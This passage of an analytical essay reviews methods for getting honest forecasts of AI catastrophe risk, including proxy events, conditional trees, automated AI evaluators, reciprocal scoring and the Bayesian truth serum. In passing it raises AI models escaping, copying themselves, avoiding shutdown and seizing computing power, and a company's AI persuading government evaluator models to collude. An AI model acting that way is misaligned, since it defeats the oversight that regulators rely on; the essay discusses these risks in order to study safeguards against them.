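where P(C|E) is the probability of the catastrophe if the proxy event happens. Suppose two reporters agree about everything except that link.

| | Worried reporter | Relaxed reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the proxy event | 20% | 20% |
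| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Both reporters get the same score on the proxy event E, whether or not E happens. The worried reporter thinks the catastrophe is about 18 times as likely as the other reporter does, but no scoring rule applied to E can show which of them is right, or whether either is sincere.

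A dishonest company can therefore understate the total risk by understating only the link. Suppose the company agrees with the worried reporter, and the regulator allows a launch only if the total is 1% or lower. The company can honestly report a 20% chance of the proxy event but report the link as 4.5% instead of 25%, which brings the total to 0.98%. Its expected score on the proxy is as good as an honest company's.

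The regulator could stop this by fixing the link himself. If he assumes 25% for every company, this one can get its launch approved only by reporting a 3.6% chance of the proxy event. That lie adds 0.027 to its expected Brier score. If the launch is worth $1 billion, a fine of a little over $37 billion times the score would deter the lie, compared with the $625 billion needed when the company forecast the catastrophe directly and could always be made to pay. But the regulator's total now depends on his guess about the link. A company that knows of a safeguard that makes an escape harmless, or of a flaw that makes it deadlier, cannot use that knowledge in its report.

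Adding more proxies doesn't solve the problem either. The regulator could ask how likely a model is to escape, how likely an escaped model is to seize computing power, and how likely it would then be to attack people. He could score each forecast if the earlier events happened. But he still couldn't score the forecast of whether an attack would lead to extinction, so the company could understate that probability instead.

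The disagreement over the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proxy can resolve and still settle little. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with the company's model Claude. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Yudkowsky called the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it in advance. One of them was Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, who had told Scientific American in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it.

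Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the ability doesn't extend far beyond fields like math and coding, and that AI could still struggle to plan a wedding. Everyone in this argument accepts that the proof exists, but they disagree about what it implies for human survival, which nobody can score.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find more informative proxies. A conditional tree is a diagram that connects a catastrophe to earlier events. For each event, a forecaster estimates how likely the catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't. An event makes a good question if it would change her estimate a lot and she thinks it might happen.

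The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of measuring how much a forecaster learns about a catastrophe from a nearer event. A participant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She gives a nearer event a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Under the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, she expects a penalty of 0.562 before she learns whether the event happened and 0.533 afterwards. Learning whether the catastrophe itself happens would reduce the penalty to zero, so she gets about 5% of the possible information from the nearer event.

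McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. They turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, which offered very little information. The most informative question overall, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, offered 6.3% of the possible information. The best question resolving by 2030 offered 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for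 more than a year. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test offered only 0.27%.

These figures are rough, because eight people produced them and spent no more than a minute on each question. They also show a trade-off, since the superforecasters learned most from events that were already disasters, while a regulator would rather be warned before a disaster happens.

The trees also depend on links that nobody has scored. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they predicted. This would expose a forecaster who said an event would raise her estimate to 25% but left it at 1% after the event happened. A forecaster who believed 25% all along but said 1% both times would pass the check.

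### What would change people's minds by 2030

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, asked people who disagreed strongly to look for such questions together. This is the 22-person study that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 worried participants were all experts. They spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing.

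In that time the skeptics' median estimate of the risk of extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to even that small convergence, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if this happened, because they put little trust in theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress produced no such abilities. Yet the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point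 of the gap, or 5% of the median pair's disagreement.

The effect may be this small partly because the participants' main differences concerned what would happen after 2030. When two people agree on how likely a nearer event is, they can't expect that learning whether it happens will, on average, narrow their disagreement about the catastrophe. For example, the worried and relaxed reporters in the table start 4.8 points apart. If the proxy event happens, the gap grows to 24 points, and if it doesn't, the gap vanishes. Because the event has a 20% chance, the average gap afterwards is still 4.8 points.

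Another highly informative question for both sides was whether other people in their group would change their minds. It is reasonable to learn from this, because trusted colleagues may have seen new evidence. But it would be a poor proxy for a regulator to use, because the people being scored would decide the answer.

Nothing suggests that these participants were insincere, but their results show how far a dishonest reporter could understate a risk without being detected. A company that believed the risk was 20% and reported 0.12% could repeat the skeptics' arguments, make good forecasts about 2030, and sound like an honest skeptic.

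### Three years of resolved forecasts

A regulator might hope to avoid the unscored link from nearer events to the catastrophe by trusting whoever has forecast those events well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test, because some people who in 2022 estimated extinction risk also answered questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

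Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

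Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
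| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The experts' higher estimates of extinction risk aren't necessarily more reliable just because they gave AI progress more than twice the probability. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will improve quickly can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

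This is weak evidence that near-term skill is unrelated to long-term judgment. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure an individual's skill precisely, and four of them depended on the same surprise about AI, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which is why predicting no change worked so well. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

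Epoch AI found something similar in its survey about 2025. People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted AI benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on average, but the difference could easily have been luck (p = 0.39). So neither study gives a regulator much reason to prefer one side's long-run view.

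### Abaluck's automated insider forecasts

The economist Abaluck (2026) proposes replacing the company's own forecast with forecasts from several AI systems, which he calls evaluators, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency or its contractor would build the evaluators, which could read but not change the code, training runs and research notes at every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned.

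Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In one of his examples, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that a biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

If the probability rose above a set level, the regulator would pause the company's development of more advanced models and send in human auditors. Work could resume once the evaluators' estimate of the risk of resuming fell. Abaluck leaves the exact level for later analysis, but thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require action.

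The evaluators would first have to prove themselves on frequent events, by forecasting when companies will release models, how unreleased models will perform on tests, and how many minor security incidents will occur. They would also forecast steps towards the dangers. For example, Abaluck cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. An evaluator could predict such a result before each new experiment. Before relying on an evaluator, Abaluck would compare its record with those of superforecasters and prediction markets.

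The scheme has an advantage over asking companies for a number, because an evaluator has no product to launch and so no commercial reason to understate the risk. The company's own AI might still persuade the evaluator to collude, which Abaluck would make harder by using models from several developers and keeping their identities secret. A company that wanted a low estimate would have to hide evidence, which he would punish severely, instead of writing down a smaller probability.

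### Does accuracy on common events carry over?

In June 2026, Abaluck estimated that the best AI models were about as accurate at forecasting as the median member of the public, but less accurate than superforecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with people on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the models beat the crowd but not the experts.

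Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that scores AI forecasts of real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of the test's questions concern weather, sports and finance, where data are plentiful, and that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but data on catastrophes are indeed scarce. AI forecasters will probably keep improving, but the harder problem for the scheme would remain even if they beat every superforecaster.

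Suppose two evaluators make identical forecasts of model releases, test scores and minor security incidents, but one puts the risk of extinction within a year at 0.1% and the other puts it at 5%. Both would pass validation with the same score. As with the worried and relaxed reporters, the regulator could not tell from the scores which estimate to trust, but here the unscored link between the nearer events and extinction would be somewhere inside a neural network.

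Habits that help on common questions can also make forecasts of rare events worse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that the strongest difference among the most successful forecasting bots was whether they limited how high or low their predictions could go. Such limits make sense on ordinary questions, where a bot that says 0.1% is often overconfident. But an evaluator that never goes below 1% couldn't report that the risk of extinction had risen from 0.01% to 0.9%.

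Weather forecasting has the same difficulty in a milder form. In *Enforcing tail calibration*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues found that leading models of British wind speeds were poorly calibrated for extreme winds. Changing how the models were trained made those forecasts more reliable but made forecasts of ordinary winds somewhat worse. The researchers could make this correction because weather stations have recorded many storms, whereas an evaluator's developers have no extinctions to learn from.

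If developers included questions about extinction in the training data, every one would have resolved as "no". Training on those scores would push the model's probability estimates towards zero, just as a forecaster's would be if the regulator could pay only when humanity survives. The developers would do better to leave those questions out, but the model would then have to extrapolate its answer about extinction from other subjects.

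If an evaluator consistently states a tenth of the correct odds, a 10% trigger goes off only when the true risk reaches 53%. Changes in its forecasts might still be useful, as long as its error stayed roughly constant. If its estimate jumped fourfold after a company started a new training run, the regulator would have good reason to investigate even if he didn't trust the estimate itself.

I think the scheme is most promising for disasters that people would survive and that resemble past events, such as cyberattacks or laboratory accidents. Evaluators of these risks could build a track record on smaller incidents, and someone would eventually find out whether they were right about larger ones. For extinction, a good record on common events shows that an evaluator reasons well about those events, and perhaps that it is worth listening to, but it can't establish that a 0.1% forecast is better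 than a 5% one.

The trigger would also leave gaps in the track record. Abaluck's forecasts assume that the company carries on as planned, so when a high forecast leads the regulator to stop the company, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The regulator could check only the forecasts that were too low to trigger a pause.

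## Scoring forecasters against one another

A regulator could also pay forecasters without waiting for any outcome, using a family of methods called peer prediction. The regulator could ask a group of experts for the probability of extinction, compare their answers and pay them the same day. The money would be worth as much to an expert who expects a catastrophe as to one who doesn't, so neither would report zero merely because only survivors can collect. But each expert's pay would then depend on what the others say, so she would have to think about them as well as about the risk.

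### Scoring against the group average

The simplest version replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the average of everyone else's reports. If an expert reports q and the others average m, her penalty is (q − m)², so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the average she expects from the others. That matches her own estimate only if she expects them to agree with her on average. If she believes the risk is 5% but expects the others to average 1%, she reports 1%.

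In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) call such a stand-in for the outcome a proxy. They tested proxy scores on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found them competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. This makes sense because a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, hardly shows whether 10% was a better forecast than 20%, while a good group average can distinguish the two immediately.

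The average is a good proxy if people's errors are independent and tend to cancel. An expert has a reason to be honest if she trusts the average more than her own estimate and thinks everyone else is honest, but not if she thinks the others have missed something. Lehmann illustrates this with a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx will type "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

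### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) choose the comparison group more carefully. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask each forecaster to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who has to predict what careful, accurate people will conclude should do well by studying the question carefully herself.

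When a regulator can observe the outcome and pay in full, a proper scoring rule makes honesty each forecaster's best strategy, whatever the others do. Under reciprocal scoring, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by abandoning it alone, and there can be other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. If Anna and Bob both say zero, Charlie can only lose by doing the modeling. The same is true if they both say 100 million, so agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium.

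To exclude the two lazy ones, Karger and colleagues also assume that Anna always works hard, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does, though not necessarily which one. The prize must be large enough to justify the work, and everyone who works hard must expect the other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept for extinction. Superforecasters and AI experts discussed the question for four months in the 2022 tournament, and the superforecasters' median was still 0.38% while the experts' was 3%. If Bob works hard and arrives at 3%, he might reasonably expect Anna to arrive at 0.38%, in which case he would score better by reporting 0.38%.

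The assumption about Anna fails if everyone has the same stake. Suppose the regulator scored three AI companies against one another. If all three reported 0.1%, they would win the full prize and get permission to launch. They wouldn't have to meet to arrange this, since each would know what the other two wanted to report.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about the truth. Let a be the weight she puts on being right and π the weight she puts on the prize. Her best report is

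(a · her own estimate + π · the average she expects) / (a + π)

In their model the two terms are equal, because each forecaster's own research is her best guide to what the others will find. But suppose she believes 10%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. She then reports 3.6%, and a larger prize would move her report closer to 2%.

Karger and colleagues discuss other ways forecasters could be dishonest. Friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers, so the organizers should keep team membership secret or score each team against several others. A forecaster might also leave out a fact she thinks the other team doesn't know. They reply that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of discovering the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article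 in a foreign language, if whoever finds it tells her teammates.

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues treat scores against real outcomes as the gold standard and scores against other forecasters as the silver standard. They would pair every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks people to predict the other team's forecasts, so that they learn within days how well they did. They would trust the silver scores only when they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict something that can eventually be checked.

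### The Bayesian truth serum

Under both methods described so far, someone with an unusual opinion does best to hide it. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that can reward her for stating it. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted, even if most people disagree with her.

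Suppose a regulator asks a large group of experts whether the risk of extinction from AI this century is above 1%. The experts all start out thinking that two situations are equally likely. In the first, the evidence is alarming and persuades 40% of experts that the answer is yes. In the second, the evidence is weak and persuades only 10%. A persuaded expert thinks the alarming situation is four times as likely as the weak one, and predicts that 34% will say yes. An unpersuaded expert predicts 22%.

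If the evidence is alarming and everyone answers honestly, 40% say yes. The average prediction was 26% (the serum uses a geometric average), so "yes" is more common than predicted and earns ln(0.40/0.26), or 0.42 points. The table gives the other scores.

| | Score for answering "yes" | Score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| If the evidence is alarming (40% say yes) | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| If the evidence is weak (10% say yes) | −0.83 | 0.16 |
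| What an expert who believes "yes" expects | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| What an expert who believes "no" expects | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of expert do best by answering honestly. The logarithmic rule gives each a second score for the accuracy of her prediction, so she has a reason to predict honestly too. The regulator doesn't need to know the 40%, the 10% or how likely each situation is.

The respondents must agree about those figures, though, and Lehmann points to published data in which people's starting beliefs often differ widely. The serum also needs a large group and a fixed list of possible answers. Honesty is again only one equilibrium. If every expert said the opposite of what she believed and reversed her prediction to match, all the scores would be the same, but the regulator would conclude that most experts were worried when most were not.

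### Markets that settle on their last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with a market. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier report and state their own probability. After each report, the organizer closes the market with some small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. The final few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else earns

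r · ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

where q is her report, q₀ is the report just before hers and r is the last one. If she raises the estimate from 5% to 10% and the market closes at 12%, she gains 0.036 points. If it closes at 4%, she loses 0.024.

Earlier participants can mislead the last one, even though she has seen everyone else's report and should be the best-informed person in the market. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two participants and a simpler rule that rewards the first for agreement. The first privately believes 49%, though everyone knows that her evidence could have led her to 99%. The second knows almost nothing. If the first honestly says 49%, the second says about the same, and the first scores −0.693. If the first says 99%, the second believes her and says about 99% too, which raises the first's score to −0.055 because the rule rewards agreement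 on a confident number more than agreement on an uncertain one.

Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough people with independent evidence report after her, which makes honesty an equilibrium. Their formula gives an upper limit on how far she can expect the last report to differ from her own belief. If each participant's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, 45 later participants are enough to keep the expected difference below one percentage point, but at 60% she needs 149.

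The lazy equilibrium, in which everyone repeats the same number, survives but becomes less attractive, because nobody after the first participant improves on the previous report or earns anything from the formula. Deviating alone can still lose points. Someone who believes 20%, but expects everyone after her to repeat 1%, would lose 0.18 points by reporting 20%. In a variant that scores each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later, participants could earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a single final report.

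They ask for experiments on their design. Lehmann reviews two tests of earlier self-resolving markets. In the first, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn about as accurately as people in an ordinary market, but so many failed the comprehension check that the participants may not have known the markets differed. The second test had only 78 participants, and the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

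### The reciprocal scoring experiments

Karger and colleagues ran the largest test of reciprocal scoring in June 2021. They asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained. One group knew that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. A second group could win the same prizes by making the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the money, so accuracy didn't affect their chances.

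The table shows each group's median error, measured relative to the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The first measure uses only each participant's middle estimate. The second also uses the high and low estimates they gave to show their uncertainty.

| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error of all estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
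| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |

On the first measure, the difference between Brier and reciprocal scoring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On the second, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the control group on both measures.

This is good evidence that people will work for a score that doesn't depend on the outcome. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the questions were about events less than a month away and the comparison group was a panel of superforecasters. Lehmann observes that participants may have assumed the panel would be close to the truth, which would have given them more reason to look for the truth than two ordinary teams predicting each other would have. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on what actually happened, which a panel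 forecasting extinction could not do. The participants had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so the experiment tested whether they would make an effort, but not whether they would stay honest when they had a reason to lie.

For their second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters. Each team estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under 13 different policies, including a mask mandate and a $20 billion vaccine prize. Nobody could check most of these answers, because the government wasn't going to try every policy. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order (correlation 0.83). Both could have taken that order from the same published models, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they were right. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small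 benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at 15%. This is reassuring, but the participants did not have the incentive to misreport that a company launching a product has.

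### Lehmann's verdict on 25 mechanisms

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honesty without checking the truth, and concluded that he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The theory is extensive, but there is little evidence, and most of it is weak. He blames their complexity, because an incentive can't affect people who don't understand it.

In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers avoided explaining how it worked and simply told participants that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It often works. In one experiment, people who only imagined donating said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who also imagined donating but had been told that honesty would earn them the most, said 47%. The assurance alone may have lowered their answers,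 and it isn't always true, since honesty earns the most only if others are honest too. An AI company that stood to gain a lot from misreporting would have its own economists check the claim.

People who understand the payments may learn to exploit them. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants played a simple peer-prediction game many times and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better. A control group paid a flat fee told the truth more often. This was a harsh test of peer prediction because the game made collusion unusually easy and honesty required no effort. But a handful of AI companies that answer the same survey every year would be in a similar position.

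Other results are more encouraging. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained their payments in full and found that people betting on one another's answers did more work than people on a flat fee, though less than people betting on the truth. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to catastrophic risk, on forecasts of low-probability events. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring made these forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. So the method can work even when probabilities are small. But researchers could measure accuracy in that experiment, which they can't do for forecasts of extinction.

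Lehmann hopes for simpler mechanisms and considers choice-matching more intuitive than the truth serum. In choice-matching, participants answer a long-range question and a nearer one that can be checked. Each person's pay depends on her own accuracy on the nearer question and on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same long-range answer. Suppose someone doubts that fusion will ever supply much energy, and so also doubts that a fusion company will reach a particular milestone by 2030. She expects the other doubters to be right about the milestone, so she expects to earn most by giving the same long-range answer as them. This would work badly for AI risk, because people who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years. An expert who is worried about extinction but expects both groups to forecast 2030 equally well has no financial reason to report her worry.

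### Are people who understand others less worried?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

These participants may have had better judgment in general, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight. But the pattern could also arise if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and expects others to agree misses the median by half a percentage point. Someone who puts it at 20% and makes the same assumption misses by 19 points, even if she is right about the risk. The tournament's strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, as we would expect if they made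 this assumption.

The first reading would be more convincing if the less worried participants had also been clearly better at forecasting real events, but they haven't been on the questions resolved so far. A regulator who gave more weight to people who predict the group's answers well might be favoring people who already agree with the group.

### Charging AI developers by survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, wants governments to use the truth serum to set fees for AI developers. Any developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join a public insurance program and pay a fee before each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely they are. Charging the fee in advance could discourage developers from taking risks that no court could punish afterwards,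 including extinction.

The survey would include the developers, because they know things about their models that the government doesn't. But they also pay the fee, which gives them a reason to understate the risk, and each can expect the others to do the same. To counter this, Trout proposes that the government either pay enough for good truth-serum scores to make honesty worth more than a lower fee, or ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

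The first remedy could be very expensive. On the yes/no question in the truth-serum example, a developer that believes "yes" might save $1 million in fees by saying "no". The lie would lower its expected score by about 0.3 points, so the government would have to pay roughly $3.4 million a point to deter it. At that rate, a developer that honestly said "yes" when the evidence turned out to be weak would owe about $2.8 million. If an honest answer could also delay a launch worth $1 billion, the rate would rise to $3.4 billion a point.

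The second remedy costs nothing and removes the direct link between a developer's answer and its own fee. Trout adds that each developer would then be willing to raise its competitors' fees, even though all of them would pay less if they agreed to give low answers. But the chance to raise competitors' fees could give developers a reason to exaggerate. And if politicians used the survey to decide how strictly to regulate AI, every developer would still want the published number to be low.

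Trout would fine developers heavily for colluding and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. That might deter an explicit agreement, but developers that all want the same low number can report it without one. His better protection is to have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, so that everyone can expect most answers to be honest. But this weakens his reason for including developers. If only 5 of 100 respondents know about a dangerous flaw, the median will barely move.

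The rules would also have to ban participants from running their own surveys just before the official one. The serum works only if people predict others' answers from their own evidence, and someone who has just read a poll will predict from the poll. Other organizations already publish surveys of AI experts, so the ban would have to cover far more than the participants, or the official survey would have to ask new questions.

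The fees could also look arbitrary. Lehmann describes a study that used the serum for long-range forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between would have earned negative ones. Developers would have good grounds to object if a regulator fined or paid them based on such scores. Trout agrees that the serum needs more testing.

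### When everyone is wrong or only one company knows

Two teams can agree perfectly and both be badly wrong. In August 2020 the forecasters in Karger and colleagues' second study gave a median of 280,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States that year, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. Anyone could see these errors within about a year, because officials were counting the deaths. If two teams both put the risk of extinction at a tenth of its true value, they would all win the prize without anyone discovering the mistake.

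Adding experts doesn't help if they all rely on the same mistaken argument. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that each participant's evidence is independent once the true outcome is fixed. If the 45 later participants in the example have all read the same three papers, the last report will depend heavily on those papers.

An expert who spots the mistake can try to persuade her colleagues before they answer, and her honest forecast will score well if she succeeds. But if she expects to fail, reciprocal scoring rewards her for repeating their error. She does better under the truth serum, as long as she expects other people to have noticed the mistake too.

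An AI company with secret test results has no such colleagues. Suppose its tests convince it that the risk is 20%, while outside experts, who haven't seen them, will say 1%. If the regulator charges $1 million times the squared distance from the experts' median, an honest report costs the company $36,100 and a report of 1% costs nothing. A flat fee would be better, because the company wouldn't pay more for telling the truth. Karger and colleagues' reply about obscure facts doesn't apply either, because the chance that any of the 50 opponents will discover the test results is close to zero.

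The regulator could send inspectors to collect the results and show them to two teams of independent experts. Reciprocal scoring would give the experts a reason to study the evidence carefully, and none of them would have a stake in the launch. But if the company hid its worst results from the inspectors, both teams would probably underestimate the risk, and the regulator would still pay them in full because their estimates agreed.

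## Experts who judge the forecast afterwards

A company's hidden test results may come out eventually. Employees leave and talk, courts order companies to hand over documents, and researchers learn more about how old models worked. The regulator could therefore use expert-judged resolution, which means waiting ten years, giving a panel of experts everything that has come to light, and asking them what probability the company should have reported. The regulator would then fine the company based on how far its report was from the panel's probability.

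An expert panel has one clear advantage over scoring the company against the outcome. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the outcome counts as zero, so any report above zero worsens the company's score. A panel can review the same ten years and still decide that the risk was 10%. A company that expects a fair panel therefore has a reason to report 10%, even though it will face the panel only if humanity survives.

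### What the panel should take into account

If the fine is $1 million times the squared difference between the report and the verdict, the company minimizes its expected fine by reporting the average verdict it expects, counting only the futures in which a panel meets. That average depends on what the regulator asks the panel.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden flaw that would certainly kill everyone, and no danger otherwise. The honest report is 10%. But if anyone is alive ten years later, the model had no such flaw, and a competent panel will find that out. If the regulator asks how dangerous the model really was, the panel will always say zero, so the company does best to report zero. The distortion is smaller for a less deadly flaw. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw that would kill everyone 20% of the time, the honest report is again 10%. In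 the cases where people survive, the panel will find the flaw 44% of the time and put the risk at 20%, and otherwise put it at zero, so its average verdict is 8.9%.

The regulator can avoid this by asking the panel what the company's own evidence supported on the day it reported. The answer is 10% in both examples, but to reach it the panel has to ignore much of what it has learned since.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) separate what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, so it should normally be irrelevant to evaluating the decision. They allow an exception when the decision maker may have known something the judge doesn't, especially if she has a motive to hide it. After a space shuttle accident, for instance, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. A decade without a catastrophe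 is much weaker evidence, since it hardly distinguishes a small hazard from one ten times as large. Courts also have to decide when an outcome is relevant to judging a decision, and the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that they do so inconsistently.

### Two mistakes that judges make

Suppose a patient dies in an operation that kills 8% of patients. Someone who accepts the 8% figure but calls the surgeon's decision bad because the patient died shows outcome bias, which is rating a decision by its result when the result is irrelevant to the decision's quality. Someone who concludes that the risk must have been nearer 20% shows hindsight bias, which is thinking a result was easier to foresee than it was. Hindsight bias is the more direct threat to a panel that has to state a probability, but outcome bias matters if the panel also decides whether the company acted responsibly.

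Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a bypass operation with that 8% death rate. The students rated each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, though all seven had counted them in their ratings.

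The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 other students about a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the safe choice at 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost. An AI company that delays a launch could likewise be judged more harshly if a competitor releases a similar model and nothing goes wrong.

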